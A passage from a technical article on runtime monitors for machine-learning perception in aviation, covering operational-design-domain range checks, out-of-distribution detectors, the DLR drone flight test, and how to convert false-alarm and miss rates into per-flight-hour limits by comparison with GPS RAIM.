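Rejecting foggy images is correct here, because the ODD requires clear weather and the ODD monitor had no weather data. Frosted-glass blur is the worrying case, because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the OOD monitor missed 84% of the errors. Presumably this blur has less effect on the four properties the monitor measures. A detector with richer features might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

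Dario and colleagues also left out the dataset's real landing footage because they had trained the network only on synthetic images, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitors would handle real pictures. Artificial changes may be unusually easy to handle. On the related task of predicting how accurate a model will be on shifted data, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that many methods worked well on corruptions made by software, but fewer than half did when the shift came from how people had collected the pictures.

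Neither the runway experiment nor the benchmarks used data from a failed sensor. The benchmarks mostly take their out-of-distribution inputs from a different dataset, and software generates the blur and fog. Flight recorders have captured some real air data faults, such as the spikes on Qantas flight 72 and the frozen vanes on the A321 from Bilbao. Running a learned detector on those recordings could show that it misses a fault, but there are far too few recordings to establish a detection rate.

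## Can the limits of the training data serve as a range check?

The simplest monitor for a learned model works like the range check on a sensor. The developer records the lowest and highest value of each operating parameter in the training data, and the monitor accepts an input only if

min_i ≤ x_i ≤ max_i for every parameter i.

Engineers at Airbus Helicopters have specified a monitor of this kind. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, which no on-board sensor measures. The network's inputs are 25 successive samples of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. A separate function marks the estimate as invalid when the inputs leave the operational design domain (ODD). The requirement for this function is a set of rules that compare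 parameters with fixed limits.

Checking fourteen ranges requires only 28 numbers, which a reviewer can read. A tester can try values inside, at and just beyond each limit, and a programmer can write the check as conventional avionics software. Valot and colleagues also include a learned OOD detector in the system, but they leave it outside the component they specify and note that the draft standard they follow does not yet cover unsupervised learning.

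The A330's sensor range check excludes angles of attack that the stall protection should not act on, whereas a limit taken from the training data excludes conditions that can occur but that the model has not learned.

### What separate ranges miss

Checking parameters one at a time lets through combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose a drone's training flights covered altitudes from 20 to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second, but the drone always slowed down when it flew low. Motion blur depends on speed divided by altitude, and suppose that ratio never exceeded 0.2 per second in training. A flight at 20 metres and 10 metres per second has a ratio of 0.5, so its pictures are 2.5 times as blurred as the most blurred training picture, even though both parameters are within range.

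Engineers who know about the dependence can let one range depend on another parameter, for instance

speed ≤ 0.2 × altitude,

which EASA's definition of the ODD allows. Choosing the right parameter can achieve the same thing. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues limited the aircraft's sideways position as an angle of ±4° from the approach path. That allows roughly 390 metres of offset at three nautical miles but only about 10 metres at the near end of the approach. A fixed limit in metres would be far too loose at one end or far too tight at the other. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose an analysis that separates deterministic dependencies like these from statistical ones.

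A range check also misses gaps within the range. If the training flights covered only 20 to 30 metres and 40 to 50 metres, the monitor would still accept 35 metres, even though there is no training data at that altitude. This is probably harmless for altitude, because people in the picture shrink gradually as the drone climbs. A gap matters more for something like time of day, because a shadow can be in the picture for only a few hours.

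More parameters also mean more false alarms. If each range accepts 99% of normal data and the parameters are independent, 20 ranges together reject 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of it. Using the lowest and highest training values instead of a 99% range helps only if there are many independent examples. A new value is equally likely to take any rank among n earlier ones, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1). For a quantity that barely changes during a flight, such as air temperature, n is the number of flights. With 50 training flights and 20 such parameters, all independent, about 55% of new flights would fall outside at least one range.

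The training data may also cover a wider range than the intended ODD. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the training images in their runway dataset lay inside the approach they had specified, and they discarded the rest. A range check with limits taken from the full dataset would have accepted approaches the model was not intended for.

### Boxes, hulls and densities

A set of separate ranges forms a box around the data. A tighter region is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. An input x is inside it if x is a weighted average of training points:

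x = Σ w_i x_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1.

The hull excludes the box's empty corners, but where the data follow a curve, it also includes the empty space inside the curve. Suppose that in level flight the angle of attack falls in proportion to 1/speed², from 10° at 150 knots to 2.5° at 300 knots. At 225 knots it should be 4.4°. The straight line between the end points passes through 6.25° at that speed, so the hull accepts a vane that reads 1.8° too high.

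A density estimate follows the data more closely. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function on each training point and combine them:

a(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − exp(−d_i²/2)),

where d_i is the distance to training point i, measured in widths of its bell. One training point at a distance of one width gives a score of 0.61, and two give 0.85. The monitor accepts x if the score exceeds a threshold, which they set by conformal calibration.

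One test compared a convex hull with a density estimate on data from experimental versions of a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. With one region removed from the data, the convex hull still accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The density estimate accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it was given the region's points as examples to reject.

However, the density estimate also rejected many valid conditions. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of normal data, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part. Half of the test points were spread evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges, and the recorded data did not cover large parts of the valid region. Christensen and colleagues caution that the result shows where data are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe.

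| Region | What the monitor checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Two limits per parameter | Accepts unseen combinations and gaps |
| Dependent ranges | Limits that vary with another parameter | Engineers must know the dependence |
| Convex hull | Whether the input is an average of training points | Fills in gaps, and fails in high dimensions |
| Density estimate | Closeness to training points | Rejects valid conditions absent from the data, and has no short list of limits to review |

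### Why the hull fails for images

Almost every new point lies outside the hull when the data has many dimensions. A point is outside if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction. Suppose there are 50,000 training points, and that all points have d independent standard normal coordinates. A new point typically lies √d from the centre. The training points' positions along the line from the centre to the new point are also standard normal, so the furthest reaches only about 4.2. A new point is therefore typically outside once d exceeds about 18. A small colour image has 3,072 values, which makes √d about 55. The developer would need roughly e^(d/2) training points to reach √d along the line, or about 5 × 10²¹ for 100 dimensions.

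New images also fall outside the convex hull of the training data, even though real images are far from independent noise. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions new samples almost surely fall outside the hull, and that the hull is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will perform. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that classifying the CIFAR-10 test images requires extrapolating beyond the hull by about 27% of its diameter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that reducing the images to 64 features does not remove the need to extrapolate. A monitor based on the hull would reject practically every new image, including the many that a good classifier gets right.

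A range check on raw pixel values accepts almost any image, even random noise, because in a large, varied training set almost every pixel is nearly black in some images and nearly white in others. To use range checks on images, a developer first has to reduce each image to a few meaningful numbers.

### The German Aerospace Center's flight test

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) did this for the drone that looked for people on a landing site. In October 2022, Torens and colleagues flew it twelve times along the same route at Cochstedt airport, with mannequins in place of people on all but the first flight. They deliberately broke the ODD's limits on half of the flights:

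| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | None |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | None |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | Speed |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Altitude |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Altitude |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° | Camera angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | Altitude and speed |
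| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape on lens | None |

One part of the monitor checked whether the drone was within the ODD's limits on altitude (20 to 50 metres), speed (up to 10 m/s) and camera angle (within 10°), and inside set boundaries on the airfield. It calculated height above the ground by subtracting the terrain elevation on a map from the drone's satellite-navigation altitude.

The other part reduced each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

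- brightness, the average grey value
- saturation, the average strength of colour
- entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the 256 grey levels, divided by its maximum of 8, which is low when contrast is low
- edges, the share of pixels where an edge filter responds strongly

Fixed limits on these numbers were meant to remove very dark or blurred pictures. A second set of limits came from the training images. The researchers fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each property and cut off the tails where they had too little data to trust the model. They used the Mahalanobis distance to check all four properties together. The system treated a detection as trustworthy only if it passed both parts of the monitor.

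The drone recorded 6,993 images. The researchers labelled a random sample of 587 by hand, which contained 684 objects to detect:

| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objects found (recall) | 51% | 87% |
| Share of detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |

If the model found 87% of the objects inside the ODD but only 51% overall, at most 59% of the objects (0.51/0.87) were in images inside the ODD. The filter therefore achieved the improvement by removing images that contained at least about 40% of the objects. That is reasonable in a test that deliberately broke the limits, but it is weak evidence of how often the function would be unavailable in normal service.

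On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The flight stayed within every ODD limit, and brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the normal flights. Only the edge value clearly differed. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any limit in between would separate the two groups.

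The test could not show that the limits were in the right places. Torens and colleagues had set them from the available training data and engineering judgement. The planned flights inside the ODD all used a speed of 5 metres per second and altitudes of 20 to 40 metres. The test included no flights at a steady 9 or 11 metres per second, or at 48 or 55 metres, where a comparison would show whether performance changes at the limit. Inside the ODD, the model still missed 13% of the objects.

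The tape was also an easy case. In the runway experiment, a monitor that used the same four properties missed most of the network's errors under medium frosted-glass blur. The Cochstedt pictures came from one airfield in good weather, with a plain concrete background, so they do not show the false-alarm rate at other landing sites. The monitor did not run on hardware independent of the model and was not connected to the autopilot, so the test did not cover a computer failure or an automatically aborted landing.

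### Turning the ODD into a monitor

The drone's monitor checked altitude, speed and camera angle with RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. A specification in RTLola consists of input streams, such as sensor readings, equations that calculate new streams from them, and triggers that raise alarms. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate the specification automatically. An engineer enters the ODD in a graphical tool, which exports each parameter with its limits and any earlier warning limits. A program then turns every limit into a trigger. The result looks roughly like this:

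```
input altitude: Float64
input speed: Float64
trigger altitude < 200.0 "too low"
trigger altitude > 230.0 "too high"
trigger speed > 10.0 "too fast"
```

The altitude limits are 200 and 230 metres because the ODD gives height above the ground and the drone's log gives height above sea level, which differ by 180 metres in this example. The engineer has to match each ODD parameter to the right column of the log by hand and get the units and offsets right. If the drone moved to an airfield 150 metres above sea level and nobody changed the offset, the monitor would accept heights of 50 to 80 metres above the ground. The rule would still be readable and pass a test against its own limits. The monitor can instead treat the first altitude in the log as zero, but that works only if the log starts on the ground and the terrain is flat.

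RTLola's equations can also use earlier values, so engineers can add rate limits, persistence filters and checks for frozen readings. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues analysed a specification for consistency and resource use before flight, then translated it automatically into a circuit on a programmable chip. The monitor can therefore run on separate hardware, which the Cochstedt test lacked. The aircraft maker Volocopter used RTLola monitors on log files, in test rigs and on test flights. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports that the specification stayed stable throughout, while each environment needed its own connection to the data.

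A monitor cannot check a condition that the aircraft has no way to measure, whatever language is used to specify the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD can require clear weather or exclude built-up areas, but the monitor needs a sensor or an outside data source to trigger on each condition. If that source fails, the monitor can no longer determine whether the aircraft is inside the ODD, and the safe response is to stop using the model.

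### Learning the limits from failures

All these limits describe where the data are or where engineers expect the model to work. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, instead learned the limits from a model's failures. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera image to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. They had no information about its training images.

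The researchers ran 500 simulations, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. They labelled each moment a success if, after a gap of five time steps, the aircraft satisfied the rule for staying near the centreline in at least eight of the next ten steps, and a failure otherwise. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict failure from conditions the aircraft can observe.

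The first tree used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow interfered with the network. Under heavy cloud, the afternoon alarms mostly disappeared. Separate ranges for time and cloud cover could not express this, because the trouble came from the combination of afternoon and clear sky.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often strayed from the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers, where skid marks covered the line. The researchers added skid marks to the observable conditions and gave the tree the last ten time steps as input. The new monitor switched control to a safe controller after a long stretch of skid marks and later returned it to TaxiNet.

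The first monitor missed the skid marks because nobody had given it information about them, so the method still depends on people to name the conditions that matter. On a real aircraft, the monitor would also need a reliable way to detect skid marks without using the network it is checking. The guarantee is only statistical. Even 500 simulations with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, under the simulated mix of conditions.

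Developers can look for the monitor's own mistakes in the same way. They propose a monitor, search the simulator for its false alarms and missed failures, and use these counterexamples to improve it. Torfah and Seshia (2022) applied this refinement to autonomous driving in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*. To limit missed failures, Torfah and colleagues weighted the errors in their taxiing experiment so that the tree erred toward false alarms.

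### How far the analogy goes

Training limits make a good range check for a few physical parameters that the aircraft can measure reliably. With three or four of them, engineers can plot the data, find the gaps and write down the dependencies. They can also fly just inside and just outside each limit to see whether the model's performance changes. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta describe a DLR simulation framework intended to generate scenarios at the edges of the ODD, where the flight test had few.

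The analogy already weakens for the helicopter's 14 parameters. Dividing each range into ten steps gives 10¹⁴ combinations, so nearly all of the box defined by those ranges contains no training examples, and the developer has to trust the network's output between them. The range check is still useful, but passing it is weak evidence that the training data included similar inputs.

The analogy fails for images because limits on brightness or edges reveal little about what a picture shows. They can detect a dark, foggy or blurred picture, so they are useful for checking the camera and the visibility. But shuffling the pixels of a photograph would leave its brightness, saturation and entropy exactly the same, and an unfamiliar object on the landing site may barely change any of the four numbers.

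## How many false alarms and missed detections per flight hour does a detector give?

Researchers measure a detector's errors per image, but certification limits apply per flight hour. Converting per-image rates to hourly rates requires three numbers that benchmarks leave out: how many images arrive in an hour, how long a false alarm tends to last, and how often unfit inputs occur.

### From images to flight hours

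At the usual benchmark setting, a detector flags 5% of normal images. A camera that takes 25 images a second takes 90,000 an hour, so even over familiar scenes the detector would flag

90,000 × 0.05 = 4,500 images per hour.

If every flagged image made the aircraft abandon a landing, and the authority classed this as a major failure, the limit would be about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The detector would exceed that limit by a factor of 450 million.

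The obvious remedy is a persistence filter. If the filter waits for k flagged images in a row, and each image is independent of the others, then

false alarms per hour ≈ 90,000 × 0.95 × 0.05^k.

The factor 0.95 is the chance that the image before the run was not flagged, and including it counts each run only once. Requiring seven flagged images in a row gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ false alarms per hour. Requiring eight gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, which meets the limit, and eight images take 0.32 seconds.

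This is too optimistic, because images in a video are not independent. If low sun is shining into the lens, it will still be shining there 40 milliseconds later.

Suppose instead that a flagged normal image has a 99% chance of being followed by another flagged one, as might happen under glare. An episode of false flags then lasts 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 images on average, or four seconds. The detector still flags 4,500 images an hour, but they now form 45 episodes. An episode reaches k images with probability 0.99^(k−1), so

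false alarms per hour = 45 × 0.99^(k−1).

With the eight-image filter, that gives 42 false alarms an hour. To reach 10⁻⁵, the filter needs

k − 1 ≥ ln(45 / 10⁻⁵) / −ln(0.99) = 15.32 / 0.01005 ≈ 1,524.3,

so k is 1,526 images, or 61 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of persistence. The detector flags 5% of normal images in every row.

| Chance that the next image is also flagged | Average episode | Episodes per hour | Filter needed for 10⁻⁵ per hour |
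|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | about 1 image | 4,275 | 8 images, 0.32 s |
| 90% | 10 images, 0.4 s | 450 | 169 images, 6.8 s |
| 99% | 100 images, 4 s | 45 | 1,526 images, 61 s |
| 99.9% | 1,000 images, 40 s | 4.5 | 13,012 images, 8.7 min |

The filter's length depends far more on how long false-alarm episodes last than on the error rate that benchmarks report. If the detector flagged 0.5% of normal images instead of 5%, in episodes of the same average length, the filter would shorten only from 61 seconds to 52.

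Even these figures may be optimistic. The formula assumes that each episode has a 1% chance of ending at every image, which makes very long episodes extremely rare, but an aircraft that flies towards a low sun for ten minutes could have glare the whole time.

Some evidence suggests that neighbouring images add little information. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor that watches the internal activity of a network that locates objects in three dimensions. When set to catch 95% of the cases it should, the monitor also flagged 83% of the good ones using one image at a time, and 77% using eight. If its scores follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, averaging eight independent images would have reduced this false-alarm rate to about 36%. By this rough measure, eight consecutive images gave about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

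Developers already account for this kind of similarity when they split their data. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues did not divide images of the same runway between training and validation, because they are too alike.

### What the filter costs in missed detections

Suppose a detector flags 60% of novel images, each independently of the last. The average wait for k flags in a row is

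(1 − 0.6^k) / (0.4 × 0.6^k) images,

which for k = 8 is 146 images, or nearly six seconds. The wait varies a lot. After six seconds the filter has still raised no alarm in 36% of cases, and after ten seconds in 17%. Getting the share of late alarms down to one in a thousand would take 39 seconds.

A six-second delay may not matter in cruise, but an airliner approaching at 140 knots on a 3° path is 16 seconds from the runway when it passes 200 feet. If the pictures become novel at that point, it has a 6% chance of reaching the runway before the alarm. On satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet, the receiver must alert the crew to a dangerous position error within six seconds. The detector would miss that deadline more than a third of the time.

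The 61-second filter is too slow to be useful here. Dario and colleagues specified an approach for their runway detector that runs from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, which takes about 75 seconds at 140 knots. If the images were novel from the start and the detector flagged every one, the alarm would come at a height of roughly 200 feet. If a problem began more than 14 seconds into the approach, the alarm would not come before the approach ended. A detector that flagged only 60% of the images would almost never produce the 1,526 flags in a row that the filter requires.

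Part of the delay comes from requiring consecutive flags. A rule that requires 13 flags among the last 25 images has about the same false-alarm rate as eight in a row if images are independent, at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. It has an 85% chance of raising the alarm within one second of novel images, compared with 13% for eight in a row. But it doesn't prevent false alarms from glare, because a four-second episode fills the 25-image window several times over.

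Correlation also affects missed detections. A benchmark of unrelated pictures gives the same 60% score to a detector that flags six in ten images of every novel scene and to one that flags every image of 60% of novel scenes and none of the others. The second detector never raises an alarm in 40% of novel scenes, and in the rest the eight-image filter delays the alarm by only a third of a second.

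### The hazard formula

Misses therefore have to be counted per episode. The rate of harmful events is

hazard rate = rate of unfit episodes × P(no timely alarm) × P(harm, given no timely alarm).

In an invented example, novel scenes occur once per 100 flight hours, the detector misses 36% of them by not raising an alarm within six seconds, and 1% of those misses lead to a hazardous outcome. The hazard rate is 0.01 × 0.36 × 0.01 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which is 360 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ for that class. To meet the limit with the same detector and the same rate of novel scenes, the aircraft would need other protection that lets only about 3 in 100,000 misses become hazardous. If 1% of misses still led to a hazardous outcome, the detector could miss at most 1 in 1,000 novel scenes.

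Engineers can estimate a sensor's rate of unfit episodes by counting failures. Alonso Alonso, in *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM*, found two satellite faults, lasting 30 and 10 minutes, in five years of data from Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. Even with so few events, we can say with 95% confidence that the expected number for such a period is below 6.3, about three times the number observed. The count depends on how a fault is defined, and using an error limit of 25.04 metres added two more.

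Novel inputs usually can't be counted in a comparable way. A novel scene that the detector misses leaves no record unless something else goes wrong, and developers tend to add the scenes they do find to the next training set, after which those scenes are no longer novel. The rate of novel scenes also changes when an airline opens a route or an airport repaints a runway.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If engineers review 10,000 landings and find 12 kinds of scene that each occurred once, the next landing has about a 0.12% chance of bringing a kind they have not seen. This estimate is useful, but it requires people to decide what counts as a "kind" of scene, and it assumes that future landings resemble past ones. It also does not measure whether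 the detector would recognise the new kind.

### How satellite navigation does the conversion

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a statistical input monitor already used in aviation, has explicit limits for both false alarms and missed detections. It checks GPS by comparing the measured distances to different satellites. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a fifth can make it possible to detect a fault, and a sixth to identify the faulty satellite.

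Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, describe a newer version for vertical guidance. The receiver calculates its position from all the satellites and again with each one left out, and raises an alert if any of these positions differs too much from the full solution. Ignoring small constant errors, the threshold for satellite n is

D_n = σ_n × Q⁻¹(P_FA / 2N),

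where σ_n is the normal spread of the difference, N the number of satellites, P_FA the permitted false-alert probability per sample, and Q⁻¹ converts a tail probability of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The receiver then adds a margin for missed alerts. The sum, called the protection level, is the smallest position error that it can promise to catch with the required probability.

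If the protection level is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the receiver reports that it cannot provide the monitoring. RAIM thus keeps both error probabilities fixed and lets availability vary. In the National Research Council's analysis, with 21 satellites working and the civilian signal still deliberately degraded, RAIM using GPS alone was available only 71% of the time for the approaches with the tightest limit.

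The required detection probability is 0.999. Lee and Van Dyke, in *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159*, combine it with an undetected satellite failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour:

10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is the requirement. This is the hazard formula with the probability of harm set to one.

The 1995 criteria allowed at most 0.002 false alarms per hour, or one in 500 hours. For approaches down to 200 feet, the probability of unexpectedly losing guidance from any cause must not exceed 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1* explains that designers allocate a fraction of this limit to false alerts. Over a 150-second approach, the full limit is 8 × 10⁻⁵, or one interruption in 12,500 approaches, which is a fair standard for a landing camera. Under the glare assumption, a detector with a six-second filter would give about 0.4 false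 alarms per approach, about 5,000 times the full limit.

RAIM engineers also have to convert limits per hour into limits per sample. The simple method counts one independent sample per correlation time, the time over which errors stay similar. With a correlation time of two minutes, an hour contains 30 independent samples, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour becomes about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per sample.

Dunik and Orejas show that this shortcut is wrong. They take half of the approach allowance, 4 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds, for vertical errors, with one sample per second and a correlation time of about 100 seconds:

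| Method | Permitted false-alert probability per sample |
|---|---|
| All 15 samples independent | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Shortcut: 15 seconds count as one sample | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Calculation with correlated errors | about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The shortcut permits about three times too many false alerts. Correlation between samples does, however, reduce the number of separate alerts here, because a single sample over the threshold raises an alert and correlated excesses cluster together. In the glare example, correlation likewise grouped 4,500 flagged images into 45 episodes. Correlation is a problem for a detector that relies on a persistence filter, because the filter is meant to remove brief episodes and correlation makes them long.

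Researchers are still studying the conversion, although aircraft have used RAIM since the mid-1990s. Song, Milner and Macabiau (2024), in *Impact of Temporal Correlation of Errors on GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, note that nobody had thoroughly investigated the number of effective samples for RAIM. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* estimates this number for ARAIM, the newer version of RAIM, by simulating an hour of correlated errors many times and comparing the risk over the hour with the risk at a single moment.

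RAIM can tolerate some error in the conversion because its measurement errors are close to Gaussian. With ten satellites, correcting the shortcut's factor-of-three error raises the threshold only from 5.07 to 5.27 standard deviations. A learned detector's scores may have much heavier tails, so the same correction could require a far higher threshold.

More importantly, the monitors differ in what they guarantee. Lee and Van Dyke emphasise that RAIM detects a dangerous position error with 99.9% probability, whichever satellite is faulty and however the fault develops. RAIM can do this because a single faulty satellite can do harm only by shifting the calculated position, and the geometry of the satellites determines how much that shift makes their measurements disagree. Lee and Van Dyke also considered a bank of filters designed for particular fault patterns. It was quite effective on those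 patterns, but they concluded that it could not meet the requirement because nobody can predict every pattern.

By that standard, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tuned on fog, blur and unrelated images would fail too. To pass, it would need a proof that any input that could cause a dangerous output also gets a high OOD score, but this is not true of learned features in general.

### How much evidence a rate requires

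Suppose a developer runs a detector for n independent hours without a false alarm. If the true rate were r per hour, the chance of that would be about e^(−rn). The chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours without a false alarm. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours. Showing that a detector meets the 1995 RAIM limit of 0.002 per hour would take only about 1,500 hours without a false alarm.

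These numbers are large, but a fleet could reach them. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year accumulate 300,000 hours in one year, and the detector could run on them without its output being connected to anything. For the approach allowance of 8 × 10⁻⁵, about 37,500 approaches would be enough. A hundred aircraft landing four times a day would complete these in a little over three months. The flights would have to be representative of later operations, including the seasons in which they take place. A new version of the model or the detector would also need a new test, unless the developer had kept all the recordings and could replay them.

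Proving a low miss rate is much harder. Showing that the miss probability is below 0.001 requires about 3,000 independent novel episodes without a miss. If such episodes occur once in 100 hours, collecting them takes 300,000 flight hours, and somebody must recognise each one without relying on the detector. For a landing camera, comparing the model's output with an accurate satellite position could at least show when the output was wrong.

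Conformal calibration still needs data, because n calibration points cannot support a false-alarm probability below 1/(n + 1). Without a persistence filter, a rate of 10⁻⁵ false alarms per hour means 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image, which would require nine billion calibration images. A developer can instead use the highest score in each hour as one calibration point. This requires only 99,999 points, but each one takes an hour of flight to collect.

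The same limit applies to misses. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns a test pilot before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. The monitor is calibrated on unsafe trajectories, so its conformal level controls the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate. Each of the paper's datasets has 50 unsafe trajectories, so the lowest miss rate the monitor could support is 1/51, or about 2%. Matching RAIM's miss rate of 0.001 would take 999 unsafe trajectories.

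### Ways around the shortage of data

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by testing only the conditions in which a failure matters. Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026) explain in *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* how the draft standard for the newer RAIM does this. A receiver may have at most 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous errors per hour. The test should fail an acceptable receiver less than 1% of the time, and pass a receiver with twice the permitted error rate less than 1% of the time. Testing this directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours.

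The total probability of a satellite fault is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻³, however, and the testers treat the risk without a fault as negligible. They can therefore simulate only hours that contain a fault and require a miss probability of at most

10⁻⁷ / (1.2 × 10⁻³) = 8.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The test takes about 380,000 trials, of which up to 45 may fail. To make the faults nearly as bad as possible, the testers choose satellite errors that are as consistent with each other as possible for the position error they cause. They increase these errors steadily until the position error is 1.5 times the protection level.

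A developer could try the same method with a learned detector by simulating only novel scenes. For the division, they would need a trustworthy upper limit on how often novel scenes occur, and for the simulation, a scene close to the worst one. A few numbers can describe any satellite fault because all such faults produce wrong distances, but nobody knows how to describe every novel image that way.

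Extreme-value extrapolation tries to estimate rare false alarms from the scores that a developer has already collected. For scores above a high level u, statisticians often use the formula

P(score > τ) = P(score > u) × (1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. At ξ = 0, the last factor becomes e^(−(τ − u)/σ). Positive values of ξ mean a heavier tail.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 independent normal scores and fits the formula to the highest 100. The fit gives ξ = 0, so a threshold 9.2σ above u should produce one false alarm per million inputs. But with 100 values, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the true ξ could plausibly be 0.1, and the same threshold would then give about 15 false alarms per million.

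The method also extrapolates only from the sources of score variation present in the calibration data. If no calibration flight met glare, the first sunny approach in winter may produce scores to which the fitted tail assigns a probability near zero.

Satellite navigation handles tails more cautiously through overbounding, in which engineers choose an error distribution wide enough to cover the real one and accept a larger protection level. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* describes fault-free error models that are valid 99.999% of the time and develops ways to bound the correlation between errors. Overbounding a detector's scores would raise its threshold and make it miss more novel inputs. The aircraft would get no indication of this loss of sensitivity, whereas RAIM can report its larger protection level.

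A designer can also limit the false-alarm probability for a whole operation, as martingale tests do, which avoids having to convert from single images. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned function meant to show that a system will stay within safe states. As long as the function is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most a chosen α. The designer can make early alarms rarer. With the paper's default settings, the limit is about 2% of α at the start of a 400-step episode, 14% halfway through, and the full α by the end.

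For an aircraft that makes one approach per two-hour flight, α = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach corresponds to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. This makes the limit much easier to state and check, although glare could still push the rate above it.

### False and nuisance alerts in the cockpit

A monitor could avoid most misses by raising alarms constantly, but the frequent interruptions would make a system impractical or even unsafe. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) gives this as the reason for a false-alert requirement.

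The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the agency's guidance on cockpit alerts, distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert. A false alert is caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed. An OOD detector that flags an image because of harmless glare gives a nuisance alert, and more reliable hardware would not reduce the number of such alerts.

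The US rule on alerts, which the FAA (2022) reproduces, requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary ones, but it sets no maximum rate. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011) describes the European rule as fully harmonised with the US one. A manufacturer therefore has to propose a rate and defend it, partly through evaluations with pilots.

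The FAA warns that too many nuisance alerts may lead a crew to ignore a real one. If one novel scene appears per 100 hours, a crew using the eight-image filter under glare would get about 4,200 nuisance alerts for every novel scene. At the 1995 RAIM limit of 0.002 nuisance alerts per hour, the crew would get one for every five novel scenes.

Not every rejected input needs an alert. The FAA notes that the failure of one of several sensors may not require the pilots' attention, but the failure of the only sensor should. If another navigation source can take over from the camera, the system could reject images silently and alert the crew only when it loses the guidance function. The alert would have to help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, which "Camera guidance lost" does far better than "image unlike training data".

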